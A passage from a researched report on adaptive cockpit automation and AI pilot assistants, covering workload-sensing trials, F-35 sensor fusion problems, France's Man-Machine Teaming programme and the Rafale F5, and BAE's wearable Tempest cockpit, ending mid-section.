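QinetiQ put six pilots through six simulated air-to-ground missions in the Cognitive Cockpit. As a pilot's measured workload rose, the software raised the level of automation. Dickson told Adams that the pilots' survivability seemed to improve, but that more trials would be needed to confirm this.

DARPA was by then funding similar work in the United States under the name Augmented Cognition. Boeing, one of its contractors, tested six people controlling uncrewed aircraft from a workstation. The number of aircraft rose from four to eight to twelve, then fell back to four. Infrared sensors on the head estimated how much oxygen the brain was using. When the reading rose, the software covered the less urgent parts of the map with translucent "fog", which it removed as the reading fell. At the highest setting, only three aircraft and their targets were left uncovered.

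Boeing reported that this more than met DARPA's goal of halving the aircraft losses that an operator could have prevented. The company had not finished analysing whether operators also matched weapons to targets faster. Three of the six subjects came from Boeing's own uncrewed combat aircraft programme.

This experiment, as Adams describes it, compared the adaptive display with one that had no adaptive help, so it cannot show whether the sensors were needed. The computer already knew how many aircraft each person was controlling, and a display that simply added fog at eight aircraft, and more at twelve, might have worked as well without them.

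An experiment by the US Navy's aviation research laboratory strengthens this doubt. Up to eight people flew simulated attacks on tanks, four missions with automated help and four without. They wore sensors, but the help came at random times and the pilot had to approve it. Early, incomplete results showed a 200 percent increase in targeting and no friendly fire. If they held up, much of the benefit came from the help itself and did not depend on good timing.

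Adams gives no accuracy figure for the workload estimates in any of these trials, so it is unclear whether a good result came from accurate sensing or from a useful display that happened to appear when people were busy.

The programme's own claims are also hard to interpret. *The Cognitive Cockpit* (Kollmorgen, Schmorrow and colleagues, 2005), which had two DARPA programme managers among its four authors, reports a 642 percent increase in working memory for an operator of Tomahawk missiles and a 241 percent increase in "executive function" for an operator of uncrewed aircraft. These must be increases in scores on particular tasks, but the paper doesn't give the scores.

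### Munich estimates workload from tasks

Axel Schulte's group in Munich relied mainly on what the pilot was doing. Its helicopter simulator had a crew of two, one of whom also commanded three reconnaissance drones. The software tracked both pilots' gaze, control inputs and speech, and treated each observation as evidence for one or more tasks in its model. If the combined evidence for a task exceeded 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, the software counted the pilot as doing it.

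Each task came with an estimate of its demands on eight mental resources: spatial and verbal forms of seeing, hearing and thinking, plus responses by hand and by voice. The software combined the demands of all current tasks and accounted for conflicts between them, so it rated reading a map while listening to the radio as easier than reading two displays at once.

Because the software also had the mission plan, it could simulate the next few minutes and predict an overload. This is an advantage over body sensors, which mostly register strain once it has begun. Richard Edwards, who managed Boeing's work, told Adams that sensors needed to predict trouble before the pilot reached even the "yellow zone".

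The assistant followed the two rules Reiner Onken had set for CASSY, plus a third that let it take over a task only when the crew could not cope and failure would be very dangerous.

In one mission, the commander forgot to send a drone to check the next part of the helicopter's route. The software predicted that planning this task while supervising another drone would overload him. It proposed the task, then accepted the proposal automatically because the helicopter was about to enter the area. In another mission, the pilot at the controls turned on the landing lights by mistake over possibly hostile territory. He was flying low and had little attention to spare, so the assistant offered a correction that he could accept with one button on the stick.

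Seven experienced military helicopter pilots made up four crews, with one pilot serving twice. They flew six missions averaging 46 minutes, which the researchers had filled with sudden events to provoke mistakes. The pilots called both of these interventions helpful. Nobody flew the missions without the assistant for comparison, so the trial shows that the software could catch real errors but not how much it improved performance.

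### How much help do fighter pilots want?

The same group then tested a planning assistant for fighter pilots commanding uncrewed wingmen. *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System* (Heilemann and Schulte, 2020) describes the simulator trial with eight active German Air Force pilots. In each mission, missile sites appeared unexpectedly and threatened the planned route, a target, an uncrewed wingman or the pilot's own fighter.

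The assistant gave one of three kinds of help. A hint named the missing task but left the pilot to create it and assign it to a wingman. A simplification proposed the task and a suitable wingman for the pilot to accept. A take-over assigned the task automatically, and the pilot could reverse it.

When a missile site threatened a wingman or the fighter, hints increased the pilots' workload ratings, because the pilots had to close a message as well as deal with the threat. Simplification and take-over made the response much faster, but had little or no effect on workload. Heilemann and Schulte had expected both to reduce it.

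Pilots tended to find take-over more appropriate than simplification when their own aircraft was in danger, but the difference was not statistically significant. They objected to take-over when the threat was less urgent. The workload ratings call for some caution because the pilots gave them after watching replays and all three missions included assistance.

The trial also tested false alarms. When a missile site threatened only the route, the rules required flying around it, but the assistant wrongly proposed or ordered an attack. These errors raised the pilots' workload only slightly. The pilots rated the mistaken take-overs more favourably than the researchers thought they deserved, perhaps because they could reverse them by pressing "decline" once. In a real attack, this would work only until the wingman fired. The ratings also suggest that pilots may be reluctant to criticise a machine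 that is wrong.

Heilemann and Schulte fixed the kind of help for each mission, so the assistant did not adapt to the pilot, despite the paper's title. They concluded that an adaptive version would need information about the pilot's workload and situation awareness. The pilots said hints would be useful for threats they hadn't noticed, but they had usually noticed the threats already. An eye tracker could help the assistant identify which threats a pilot hasn't noticed.

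### Fitting the sensors to a fighter pilot

People differ in their signals and in how those signals relate to workload. In DARPA's first tests, in March 2002, about eight people played a naval air-defence game while four teams tested their sensors. Kollmorgen and colleagues report that some measures followed the number of aircraft on the screen to a similar degree in everyone, while others varied widely from person to person. When the US Navy built its own Cognitive Cockpit, it replaced QinetiQ's sensor system, partly because the team thought it was too complicated to train for each individual. The replacement used a neural network with EEG, heart and eye signals, and it also had to be trained on examples of known workload.

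Movement is harder to deal with. The Navy's system had to filter out blinks and large head movements even in a simulator, where the pilot moves less than in flight. In a hard turn, a fighter pilot strains the leg and stomach muscles to keep blood in the brain, breathes in short bursts and turns a heavy helmet to look for the enemy. All this disturbs the heart and EEG readings when a workload estimate would be most useful. A simulator that doesn't generate g-forces can't show whether the filters would work in those conditions.

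The sensors also have to be practical to wear. Jim Patrey, who worked on aviation training for the US Navy, complained to Adams in 2005 that most of them needed gel, took a long time to fit and were expensive, with no proven training value.

Even an accurate estimate of workload can lead to badly timed help. In an interview with Avionics (2005), Dylan Schmorrow, who ran DARPA's programme, explained that software should simplify a map only while the operator is overloaded, because the hidden details are valuable. But the simpler map lowers the operator's workload, so the software restores the details, which may overload the operator again. Designers can make the software switch more slowly, but then the simpler map appears late and stays too long.

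Pilots had objected to the safety net because it would override them. Contracts agreed before flight address much of that objection, but they don't cover how the data is used afterwards. QinetiQ was also studying whether EEG could distinguish novices from experts, partly because students are sometimes reluctant to admit they aren't ready for the next level. A pilot could reasonably welcome a sensor that triggers chaff but object to an instructor seeing its data.

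### The Army's experiment of 2025

The US Army has recently tested how such a system should hand tasks over. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory exercise in which 24 Army aviators handled four simultaneous tasks. A model of their workload determined when automation should step in. In some sessions the software took over a task by itself, and in others the aviator had to agree first. The researchers also varied whether the display explained what the automation was doing and why. They recorded heart activity, pupil size and gaze to measure the effects.

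With voluntary handovers, aviators kept a better understanding of the situation as tasks passed between them and the automation, relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking on it. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the explanatory displays increased workload and made the aviators worse at monitoring the system. This result complicates the 2024 review in which Vogl's group called transparency crucial. The researchers now recommend a plain display by default, with explanations on request or in selected phases of flight.

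In the study, a statistical analysis of the workload measurements was about 97 percent accurate at identifying which kind of display an aviator had used. That figure does not measure how accurately software detected an overloaded pilot.

The preference for voluntary handovers supports using PACT's level three for ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about what suits a pilot with seconds to avoid a missile. In that case, contracts agreed before take-off still seem better, provided they are few and simple enough to remember.

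The British and Munich pilots flew simulators, Boeing's operators sat at a workstation, and the Army's aviators worked in a laboratory, so none of these experiments took place in a real aircraft. In 2005 Edwards told Adams he would be "amazed" to see the technology in complex operational displays within ten years. Designers have since proposed similar sensors for the pilot's helmet in Tempest, Britain's next fighter, but in late 2025 the Army was still working out whether the software should request permission before it helps.

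## Sensor fusion in the F-35

The F-35 aims its own sensors without needing the pilot's permission, and has done so in squadron service since 2015. Its software combines reports from several sensors and aircraft, a process called sensor fusion, to produce one track for each object. A track is a running estimate of where the object is, where it is heading and what it is.

In older fighters, pilots did much of the sensor fusion in their heads. Four engineers at Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, recall in *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington et al., 2018) that a pilot spent "precious minutes" setting up radar scans, adjusting their tilt, gain and refresh rate, and watching several displays to run one intercept. They write that the company wanted to return the pilot to "the role of tactician".

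### From five sensors to one track

The F-35 has a radar, receivers that pick up signals from other radars, six infrared cameras that together cover every direction, a magnifying infrared camera for targeting, and a radio suite that can also help identify other aircraft. Data links add reports from friendly forces.

These sensors rarely detect the same things. Aviation Today (2018) reported an example from Thomas Frey, Lockheed's chief scientist for fusion. With 35 aircraft nearby, the infrared cameras might detect all of them but give only their directions. The receivers might pick up 22, and the radar might have six in view. If direction could not be used to rule out any matches, there would be more than a billion ways to match the six radar reports to the 35 infrared ones.

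Each time a report arrives, the software determines whether it belongs to an existing track or might be something new, a step called data association. The software then updates the object's position and velocity and the estimated error in each. It also updates the object's identity (whose side it is on, its class and its type) and the confidence level for each part.

About once a second, the software ranks the tracks and checks whether each is accurate and complete enough. If something is missing, a scheduler picks a sensor and mode that could supply it. The scheduler must also leave time to search, because a radar that only refines known tracks won't find new ones.

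Mike Skaff, who was principal engineer for the pilot's controls and displays, described a typical case in Second Line of Defense's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012). The infrared cameras find an aircraft but can't measure its distance, so the software automatically points the radar along the same line to measure it. If the aircraft then leaves the radar's view, which covers about a quarter of the sphere around the fighter, the cameras keep tracking it, again without any action by the pilot.

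People on the ground make some of these decisions long before the flight. The software identifies a radar signal by comparing it with a file of known signals. This file is part of a package of mission data that also sets how the radar and receivers share time. In 2017 the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) reported that the laboratory producing this data needed 12 to 15 months to deliver a fully verified set. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the laboratory also had too few signal generators to imitate a dense modern air defence. An F-35 pilot may therefore depend on an identification that nobody has tested under realistic conditions.

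### A bearing and a range

In an example with invented numbers, an aircraft is 60 kilometres away. The infrared camera measures its bearing to within 0.1 degrees, but the range could be anything from 20 to 100 kilometres. The radar measures range to within 50 metres, but bearing only to within one degree, which at this distance is about a kilometre to each side.

| Source | Uncertainty in range | Width at 60 km | Area where the aircraft could be |
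|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera | 80 km | 210 m | 17 km² |
| Radar | 100 m | 2.1 km | 0.21 km² |
| Both | 100 m | 210 m | 0.02 km² |

If both measurements are right, the aircraft must be where the two areas overlap. The overlap is a tenth of the radar's area and about one eight-hundredth of the camera's.

Real measurement errors have no fixed limits, so a standard method weights each measurement by one over the square of its typical error. If the camera's typical bearing error is 0.1 degrees and the radar's is 1 degree, the camera's bearing gets a weight of 100 and the radar's a weight of 1. The combined error is 1/√101, or 0.0995 degrees, barely better than the camera alone. Nearly all the improvement comes from combining the camera's bearing with the radar's range.

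Fusing two sensor reports works only if both describe the same aircraft. If jamming shifts the radar's bearing by two degrees, for example, the reports are about two kilometres apart, further than the expected errors allow. The software then starts a second track, and the pilot sees two enemies instead of one.

The opposite mistake, merging two aircraft into one track, is harder to notice. Suppose two aircraft are flying half a degree apart, or about 500 metres, at slightly different ranges. The camera detects only the left one and the radar only the right one. Half a degree is within the radar's expected error, so the software merges the reports, and the pilot sees a single aircraft on the left one's bearing at the right one's range. The track also looks precise, because the calculated uncertainty is still the small patch in the table. That calculation includes measurement error but not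 the chance that the sensors measured different aircraft.

Designers can make the matching rule stricter, which prevents some mergers but creates more duplicates, or looser, which does the reverse. If the pilot has time to wait, a few more reports will often resolve the ambiguity.

### What the pilot can see and ask for

The pilot sees the results on a 20-by-8-inch touchscreen and on the helmet visor. Ideally, each object appears as one symbol. When the infrared cameras detect a missile launch, a voice gives its direction, a symbol on the visor marks the missile, and another on the touchscreen marks where it came from.

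Pilots can request information about a particular target or have the system focus on it. They can also steer the targeting camera by hand. Engineers added a control that lets through only one sensor's tracks, because test pilots would otherwise have struggled to check that sensor by itself.

Pilots can also program a rule for when the evidence is good enough to declare an aircraft's identity under the rules of engagement. A rule might require a certain type of radar signal and a minimum level of confidence, and the software then checks each track against it. As with the Cognitive Cockpit's contracts, the pilot sets the conditions in advance, but here they apply to a conclusion about an aircraft's identity rather than to an action.

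Pilots mostly can't see how the software matches reports. Lemons and colleagues describe no display that shows which reports it combined, which pairings it rejected or how close the choice was. This is reasonable up to a point, since a pilot who had to approve every match would in effect be operating separate sensors again. But it also gives the pilot no obvious reason to question a wrongly merged track.

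### Two symbols for one aircraft

F-35s in a flight of four share data over a link called MADL. Frey told Aviation Today that each aircraft sends only what its own sensors have measured, and he calls information from other aircraft "rumors". If an aircraft passed on a rumor as its own observation, the aircraft that first reported it might receive it back and count it as independent confirmation.

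This precaution did not prevent other errors. In April 2016 J. Michael Gilmore, who then ran DOT&E, told the Senate that F-35s had performed poorly at detection and sensor fusion in a realistic environment full of electronic signals. Gilmore (2016) added that the problem was worse when several F-35s flew in formation. When aircraft share data, the software has more information, but also more reports that it can match wrongly.

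Gilmore's office later gave details, which Defense Update's *Missing Links in the Kill Chain* (2017) quotes. Some tracks split wrongly, and some single targets appeared as several. Fusion sometimes added clutter instead of reducing the pilot's workload. Pilots learned to turn off some sensors to remove the duplicates, a method Gilmore called "unacceptable for combat". Turning sensors off gave pilots back part of the job fusion was supposed to take over and removed information that might have shown which track was real.

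Sometimes the error began in the sensor. An official report on earlier software, quoted by Business Insider, found that the six-camera infrared system had high false-alarm rates and produced false target tracks. In an aircraft that cues its sensors automatically, a false track may also take radar time away from real targets.

Lemons and other Lockheed engineers call the amount and detail of the data arriving over MADL one of the largest challenges in designing fusion. They write that the last few software builds of the main development phase were meant to reduce display clutter, but they don't report how many false tracks remained.

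The F-35 reportedly achieved a 20-to-1 kill ratio in simulated combat at Red Flag, a US Air Force exercise, in early 2017. This is good evidence that the F-35 could win even with imperfect fusion. It doesn't show how much fusion contributed, because the aircraft is also hard to detect on radar, and the result depended on tactics and opponents.

### More information than a pilot can use

Skaff (2013) argued that information had replaced the fighter's physical performance as the main factor in winning an air battle. If he is right, designers will always be tempted to show the pilot more information.

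Many pilots like the result. In Lockheed Martin's *Outsight In*, Major Christopher Jeffers of the US Air Force says, "The F-35 knows what you want," and Colonel Brad Bashore praises how much data the aircraft can take in and share. Scott McLaren, a former F-16 pilot who moved to the F-35 in 2010 and was a Lockheed test pilot by 2018, discussed the combat advantages of fusion with Laird at a conference that year.

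Accounts from the test programme are less favourable. *F-35 Continues to Stumble*, by the government spending watchdog POGO, describes pilots trying to test-fire short-range missiles. The symbols on their visors blocked their view of the target and were unstable while they tried to track it.

None of these accounts includes a workload measurement like the one Boeing took from its helicopter crews. The praise appears on the manufacturer's website or comes from one of its employees, while the complaints concern software that was still in development. The praise and the complaints could both be accurate, because a pilot can find one fused picture much better than five separate ones and still find it crowded.

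Better fusion can remove duplicate symbols, but 35 real aircraft will still produce 35 tracks. The F-35 deals with this partly by ranking the tracks, giving nearby targets high priority because the pilot will probably have to make decisions about them soon. Prioritizing nearby targets is much simpler than inferring the pilot's plan, as the Pilot's Associate tried to do, and is probably more reliable. It could still give too little weight to a distant aircraft that matters more to the mission.

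### The software since then

The latest public assessment, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, covers the year to September 2025. It contains no count of false tracks, so it doesn't show whether the problems of 2016 persist. The main problem it reports is that new software arrives late and breaks functions that used to work.

The military had planned to field a version called 30R08 in March 2023, after three rounds of development. By the end of September 2025, it had gone through at least thirteen rounds and was still not in service. That year, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on it, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, but the testers found the most recent version more stable.

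Newer F-35s have more powerful computers and a new cockpit display. The programme disabled some combat functions that older F-35s had so that the new hardware would work reliably enough for delivery. The manufacturer had delivered 158 of the newer aircraft by the end of September 2025, and DOT&E counted none of those delivered to the US services as combat-capable.

Pilots sometimes also have to reset the mission systems in flight, which DOT&E warns could have "severe consequences" in combat. Nobody knows exactly how often this happens, because the maintenance system doesn't log the resets automatically and pilots have tended to under-report them. Such a failure is probably more serious in an F-35 than in a fighter with separate displays, where the pilot can lose the radar picture and still have the other displays.

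### Where fusion stops

IEEE (2020), the electrical engineers' association, distinguishes data fusion, which estimates the state of the world, from resource management, which plans and controls the response. The F-35's software does a little resource management when it directs its own sensors. Fusion does much of the same work as the assessors in the Pilot's Associate, but it leaves the tactical plan to the pilot. When an enemy fighter appears, fusion doesn't recommend an attack, propose an escape route or send another aircraft to investigate.

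Pilots have therefore already accepted software that controls much of what they know. This is a useful but partial precedent for an AI assistant, because a pilot can correct a misdirected radar much more easily than a misdirected uncrewed wingman.

Uncrewed wingmen would also complicate the fused picture. *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* (Mitchell and Schuck, 2024) points out that engineers have to tune a fusion engine to particular sensors. A fighter's engine is tuned to that fighter's own. In 2018 the MADL data link was still used almost entirely between F-35s, while most other aircraft used an older link, Link 16. The Link 16 standard allows so much variation that a message meant to help can confuse the receiving aircraft's software, Greg Lemons told Aviation Today. F-35 pilots have since commanded drones from a tablet in trials, but sending a drone an order is simpler than fusing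 its sensor data. If the engine fails to recognize that a wingman and the F-35 have detected the same enemy aircraft, the pilot could see two enemies and send another wingman after the one that doesn't exist.

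## France's Man-Machine Teaming programme

The F-35's fusion software shows what is around the aircraft, and the pilot plans what to do. In 2018 France began studying software that would also help with the planning. The DGA, the French defence procurement agency, awarded the contract for this programme, Man-Machine Teaming (MMT), to the electronics company Thales and to Dassault Aviation, which builds the Rafale fighter.

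Dassault Aviation's *Launch of the Man Machine Teaming advanced study programme* (2018) says that armed forces minister Florence Parly officially launched the programme on 16 March 2018. Jean-Michel Hermer, who ran combat-drone programmes at Thales, told Journal de l'Aviation that the DGA had awarded the 36-month contract on 18 December 2017. The budget was €30 million.

### Thirty-eight small projects

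Most of the ideas were to come from outside Dassault and Thales. The two companies would act as "architect and integrator", as Journal de l'Aviation reported at the launch, while start-ups, smaller firms and laboratories did the exploratory work. Hermer expected two calls for proposals, a year apart, each with at least twenty topics. Workshops with serving aircrew would help identify problems with existing equipment. Proposals could be only a page or two long, and the DGA helped select them.

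Dassault Aviation's *Human-machine interface* reports 19 projects under way by the end of 2018, involving 16 companies, 8 start-ups and 4 laboratories. A second round of 19 followed in November 2019. Hermer had said each round would last 12 to 18 months, so the second probably ran past the original end date of December 2020.

The projects covered six themes. The examples below come from Hermer's interview, and the match between example and theme is approximate.

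| Theme | An example of what AI might do |
|---|---|
| Virtual assistant and smart cockpit | Learn how a particular pilot works and adapt to that pilot |
| Human-machine interaction | Choose when and in what form to present information |
| Mission management | Adjust the flight path to outside conditions |
| Intelligent sensors | Change a sensor's mode when the mission enters a new phase |
| Sensor services | Give the pilot the one fact needed from an image instead of the image |
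| Support and maintenance | Predict which part is about to fail |

### Guardian angel, analyst, adviser, delegate

Dassault called the whole concept a "cognitive air system". Its software would observe the crew and the enemy, try to predict what each would do next, and use this to decide what help to give the crew.

*Collaboration agent Humain*, a set of conference slides by two Dassault engineers (Dargent and Huet, 2019), gives cockpit software four roles: guardian angel, analyst, adviser and delegate. The slides don't mention MMT, but they set out the same idea while its first projects were running. Judging by the names, the analyst would probably interpret a radar signal, the adviser would suggest a response, the delegate would carry out a task the crew had handed over, and the guardian angel would watch for danger, much like the "safety net" that British pilots had resisted.

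In a sample conversation, the pilot asks how dangerous a threat is, and the software answers that it is a short-range weapon that can reach five nautical miles. The pilot then asks what altitude would avoid it, and the software suggests 40,000 feet. Five nautical miles is about 30,400 feet, so an aircraft at 40,000 feet would be out of range even directly above the site. The pilot can therefore use the first answer to check the second. But if the software has misidentified the weapon, both answers are wrong, and the pilot cannot detect the error by comparing them.

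Dargent and Huet proposed answering such questions with an ontology, a structured description of things and how they relate, such as which missile belongs to which launcher and how far the missile flies. This resembles the rules in the Pilot's Associate. They also wanted to combine the ontology with software that learns from data, but listed this as an unsolved problem.

Another question in the slides shows why the software and the crew need the same understanding of the mission. The pilot asks how long the aircraft can stay in the area, and the software replies, "45 minutes". In an invented example, the aircraft has 5,000 kilograms of fuel and burns 50 a minute. It needs 2,000 to get home and must keep 750 in reserve, which leaves 2,250, or 45 minutes. If the pilot plans to meet a tanker instead, and reaching it takes only 500 kilograms, the answer is 75 minutes. The calculation is simple,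 but it is hard for the software to determine which plan the pilot has in mind, as it was for the Pilot's Associate thirty years earlier.

### When the software doubts the crew

Dargent and Huet also wanted the software to judge whether the crew could still do their work. It would estimate the crew's physical and mental state, using sensors worn by the crew or mounted in the cockpit, and compare this with the demands of the current task. It would also compare how the crew used the controls with what the task normally requires. If the crew fell short, the system could reconfigure itself, for example by dividing the tasks differently.

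The slides describe this as a move from "subordination", in which the crew give orders and the system obeys, to "coordination", in which the two share the work. This is in tension with Thales' *Launch of the Man-Machine Teaming advanced study programme*, which promised a human "constantly maintained in the decision loop". If the software concludes that a pilot can't cope and takes over a task, the pilot is out of the loop, at least for that task. The Cognitive Cockpit addressed this with a contract agreed before take-off. Dargent and Huet listed the relationship between human and virtual agent as an open problem, along with trust and certification.

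### One project with a name

Dassault does not name any of the 38 projects or give any results in its account of MMT. Rauffet, a researcher at the Université Bretagne Sud, includes one of the projects, PRECOGS ("poly-recognition of cognitive states"), in a list of his contracts. It belonged to the first batch, ran from 2019 to 2021 and was worth €140,000.

Two postdoctoral researchers, Alexandre Kostenko and then Lama Diallo, worked on software to classify an operator's mental state and "control mode", meaning how the person is handling a situation, for instance by planning ahead or by reacting to one event after another. The distinction could matter in a cockpit because two pilots may have the same heart rate while one is following a demanding plan and the other has lost track of it, and only the second needs the assistant to intervene.

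Kostenko had written his doctorate on a real-time workload indicator for people supervising drones. In 2016 and 2017 he worked on a €90,000 project with Dassault that trained software to recognise operators' states from body signals and adjust the cockpit's dialogue accordingly. MMT's small grant therefore kept an experienced researcher working on a problem he already knew.

Rauffet's thesis also covers a laboratory experiment on control modes. Participants wore infrared sensors on the head, like those in Boeing's trial, during MATB-II, a computer test in which people handle several flight-like tasks at once. Such an experiment can show whether a signal changes when people are under stress, but not whether software would classify a pilot correctly in a manoeuvring Rafale.

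If all 38 projects had cost as much as PRECOGS, they would have used about €5.3 million of the €30 million. Other projects may have cost far more, or Dassault and Thales may have spent much of the rest on their own work. Dassault's account doesn't give a breakdown.

Several related French projects ran alongside MMT but were not among its results. Dassault started a research chair with the Toulouse aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO in 2016 to study how crews and aircraft systems work together. *Mise en place d'un contexte militaire d'évaluation d'une technologie ISAE* (Guillou, 2019) describes a test rig for adaptive displays that Guillou built as a naval officer on placement at Dassault. He wrote a combat scenario, checked it with air force personnel, built a cockpit interface for it and connected the school's equipment for measuring mental workload. Experiments were to begin in March 2020.

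CAB was a 48-month project on a virtual assistant at the research institute IRT SystemX. Dassault's partners there were a telephone company, the national railway and the operator of the electricity grid. They planned a cockpit demonstrator with an assistant that would learn from the expert as well as teach. The mix of partners makes sense because a grid controller facing an unfamiliar fault has much the same problem as a pilot facing an unfamiliar threat. With such a mix, much of the work would not be specific to fighters.

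IRT Saint Exupéry's *PEP-hiTE* (2021) came closest to addressing whether human-machine teaming helps. The 36-month, €1.6 million project aimed to build a platform for measuring how well a person and an AI work together in military aviation, using pupil size, heart rate and behaviour. Ifri's *Human Machine Teaming and the Future of Air Operations* argues that human and machine together offer more than either alone, and a platform like PEP-hiTE could test that claim for a particular cockpit. The public descriptions of these neighbouring projects cover plans and equipment, so they show only what Dassault and its partners wanted to find out.

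Dassault's account includes no named project for intelligent sensors or mission management, two of the themes that matter most to a fighter crew.

### The Rafale F5 and its drone

Dassault had meant to use MMT's results in later versions of the Rafale and in the new fighter of the joint FCAS programme. Since the joint fighter project collapsed, the Rafale has become the more important of the two. Newdick (2026), in *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*, reports that France is speeding up the Rafale's next major upgrade, the F5 standard.

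The DGA awarded the first equipment contracts in September 2026. *La DGA amorce le standard F5 du Rafale* (Dagouret, 2026) describes sensors that can work together without pilot action and a new Thales radar with more computing power for AI. Hermer had described almost the same goal in 2018, saying AI could spare the pilot from changing sensor modes. The F-35 already does much of this. A new data link, harder to detect and jam, should help the Rafale stay in contact with other aircraft in hostile areas. As of September, the DGA planned to launch full development at the end of the year, according to *Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français* (Boero, 2026).

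The F5 will also be able to fly with an uncrewed combat aircraft. Dassault Aviation describes the uncrewed aircraft as a versatile stealth design that draws on nEUROn, its experimental drone. Janes reports that the Rafale's crew will operate it from the cockpit using AI. France also wants to take smaller steps before then. Business Standard's *France plans trials of AI-powered 'wingmen' for Rafale jets by 2028* (2026) describes an effort to prepare the air force for crewed-uncrewed teaming.

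Dassault has meanwhile added AI partners. At the Paris Air Show in June 2025, Dassault Aviation (2025) announced a research agreement with AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, on several uses of AI in air combat. In November, Dassault Aviation (2025) announced a partnership with cortAIx, Thales's AI arm, covering observation, situation analysis, decision-making, planning and control for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In January 2026, Dassault led a $200 million funding round for Harmattan AI, a start-up founded in 2024. Dassault says Harmattan will develop AI for the Rafale F5 and the combat drone, particularly for controlling uncrewed aircraft.

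Both partnerships therefore cover the fighter and the drone together, whereas the US Air Force buys its wingmen's software separately from the aircraft. Designing the two together should make it easier for the cockpit assistant and the drone to use the same description of the mission. It may also make the French air force more dependent on Dassault's choice of suppliers, although Dagouret reports that a more open mission system will give the forces more freedom to adapt the F5 themselves.

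On 22 September 2026, Dassault Aviation (2026) announced that it had flown two new AI algorithms on a Rafale. Its own engineers developed one and worked with cortAIx on the other. Dassault considers both mature enough for future upgrades. This is progress from 2018, when Hermer expected no flight tests. But *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* (Satam, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose what the algorithms do or how it tested them. Outsiders can't tell whether either algorithm came from an MMT project or helped a pilot fly better.

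Reports differ on whether Dassault has the data it needs. Satam writes that the company now has operational data of sufficient quality, while Indian Defense News' *Dassault Flight-Tests Two New Artificial Intelligence Algorithms On Rafale Fighter Jet* (2026) lists access to such data as a remaining challenge, along with limited onboard computing power.

### "Controlled and supervised"

The companies' promises about human control have hardly changed since 2018. The AMIAD agreement includes the phrase "keeping Man at the heart of decision-making", and the companies describe the AI in both the cortAIx partnership and the Rafale flights as "controlled and supervised".

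These phrases could describe several very different cockpits. A pilot who must approve each order to the drone and a pilot who has ten seconds to cancel one are both supervising it, but the first cockpit is at level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and the second is at level six. France has ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons, which limits firing but largely leaves open who chooses the route, the sensor or the target to investigate.

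Dassault also says its work with cortAIx follows the EU's AI Act. This is a voluntary commitment at most, because the Act exempts AI made exclusively for military use. A list of each function's level of automation would be more informative than any of these statements.

### Can small studies add up to an assistant?

There is a good case for starting with small studies, because a €140,000 project that fails costs little. McDonnell's Pilot's Associate, which the team had to rebuild because it ran so slowly, shows the risk of starting with a large project. Hermer was willing to fund two answers to the same question if they used different technologies. MMT also drew on fields outside defence. Hermer pointed to the car industry, where engineers were already teaching software to interpret images for self-driving vehicles.

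An assistant whose parts each work well can still fail because of how they interact. Suppose one team builds a reliable detector of pilot overload and another builds a good route planner. A missile site appears, the detector registers that the pilot is overloaded, and the cockpit holds back all but the most urgent messages. The planner has a safe route ready but needs the pilot's approval. Both teams could have passed their own tests without deciding whether that request counts as urgent.

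MMT's organisers did not expect it to produce an assistant. Hermer said the projects would begin at technology readiness level two or three, and he hoped to raise them by one or two levels. On this nine-level scale, level three is a laboratory proof of an idea and level nine is equipment proven in service. Complete success would have left the projects at about level five, with components tested in realistic conditions. It would be unfair to blame the programme for not producing an assistant on that budget and at that stage.

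The stronger criticism concerns the years since, because Dassault and Thales took on the job of integrating the results, and two unexplained algorithms are weak evidence that they have done it. A trial in which the same Rafale crews fly the same missions with and without the assistant would settle the matter. Boeing made that comparison with its helicopter associate, but it first needed an $80 million programme to build an associate good enough to test.

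## The Tempest cockpit: virtual displays, helmet and assistant

While Dassault is adding AI to an existing cockpit, BAE Systems, the British defence company designing Tempest (Britain's name for the GCAP fighter), wants to remove most of the physical instruments. In the "wearable cockpit" that BAE Systems (2017) unveiled, the pilot's helmet would project displays and controls in front of the eyes instead.

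The main reason is lack of space. In *The 'wearable cockpit' could change fighter-jet controls forever*, Flaig quotes Suzy Broadbent, a human factors manager at BAE, who says each new sensor or weapon leaves engineers "scrabbling around almost for buttons". A virtual panel has no such limit, and engineers could change it without grounding the aircraft for costly work. But they would still have to test the software, and the F-35's long-delayed 30R08 version shows how slow that can be.

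### Looking, pointing and speaking

Broadbent says the cockpit would have no real buttons or displays and would look black to anyone without the helmet. The pilot would see virtual displays where the panels used to be, and could also lay terrain, restricted airspace or a window tracking a target over the view outside. Pilots could choose the number, size and position of the displays to suit themselves and the mission. For example, the route and fuel might take up most of the space on the way to the target, and threats and weapons might replace them during the attack.

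The cockpit would track the pilot's eyes and enlarge whichever display the pilot looks at. The same physical button could work the radar when the pilot looks at the radar picture and the radio when the pilot looks at the radio panel. The pilot could also move a display with a hand gesture or give commands by voice.

Each method has a weakness. People look at many things they don't want to select, so a glance alone can't safely trigger a command. Even if pilots must confirm a selection with a button, they may select the wrong display if their eyes flick to a missile warning as they press it. Pilots also find it difficult to speak while straining against g-forces. In a 9 g turn, a 4-kilogram arm feels as if it weighs 36 kilograms, which rules out most gestures.

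BAE therefore plans to keep a stick on one side and a throttle on the other, for hard manoeuvres and for safety. Both will be covered in buttons, which may remain the most useful controls in a fight. Visitors who tried an early virtual cockpit at the 2018 Farnborough air show controlled it with buttons on two joysticks, according to EDR Magazine's *BAE Systems, the Team Tempest integrator*.

A pilot can find a real switch by feel while watching another aircraft, but a virtual switch has nothing to feel. A click in the earphones or a vibration in the glove could confirm that the pilot has pressed it, but neither would guide the pilot's finger to it. Moving the displays around makes this worse, because the pilot can no longer find them by habit.

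### Keeping the symbols in place

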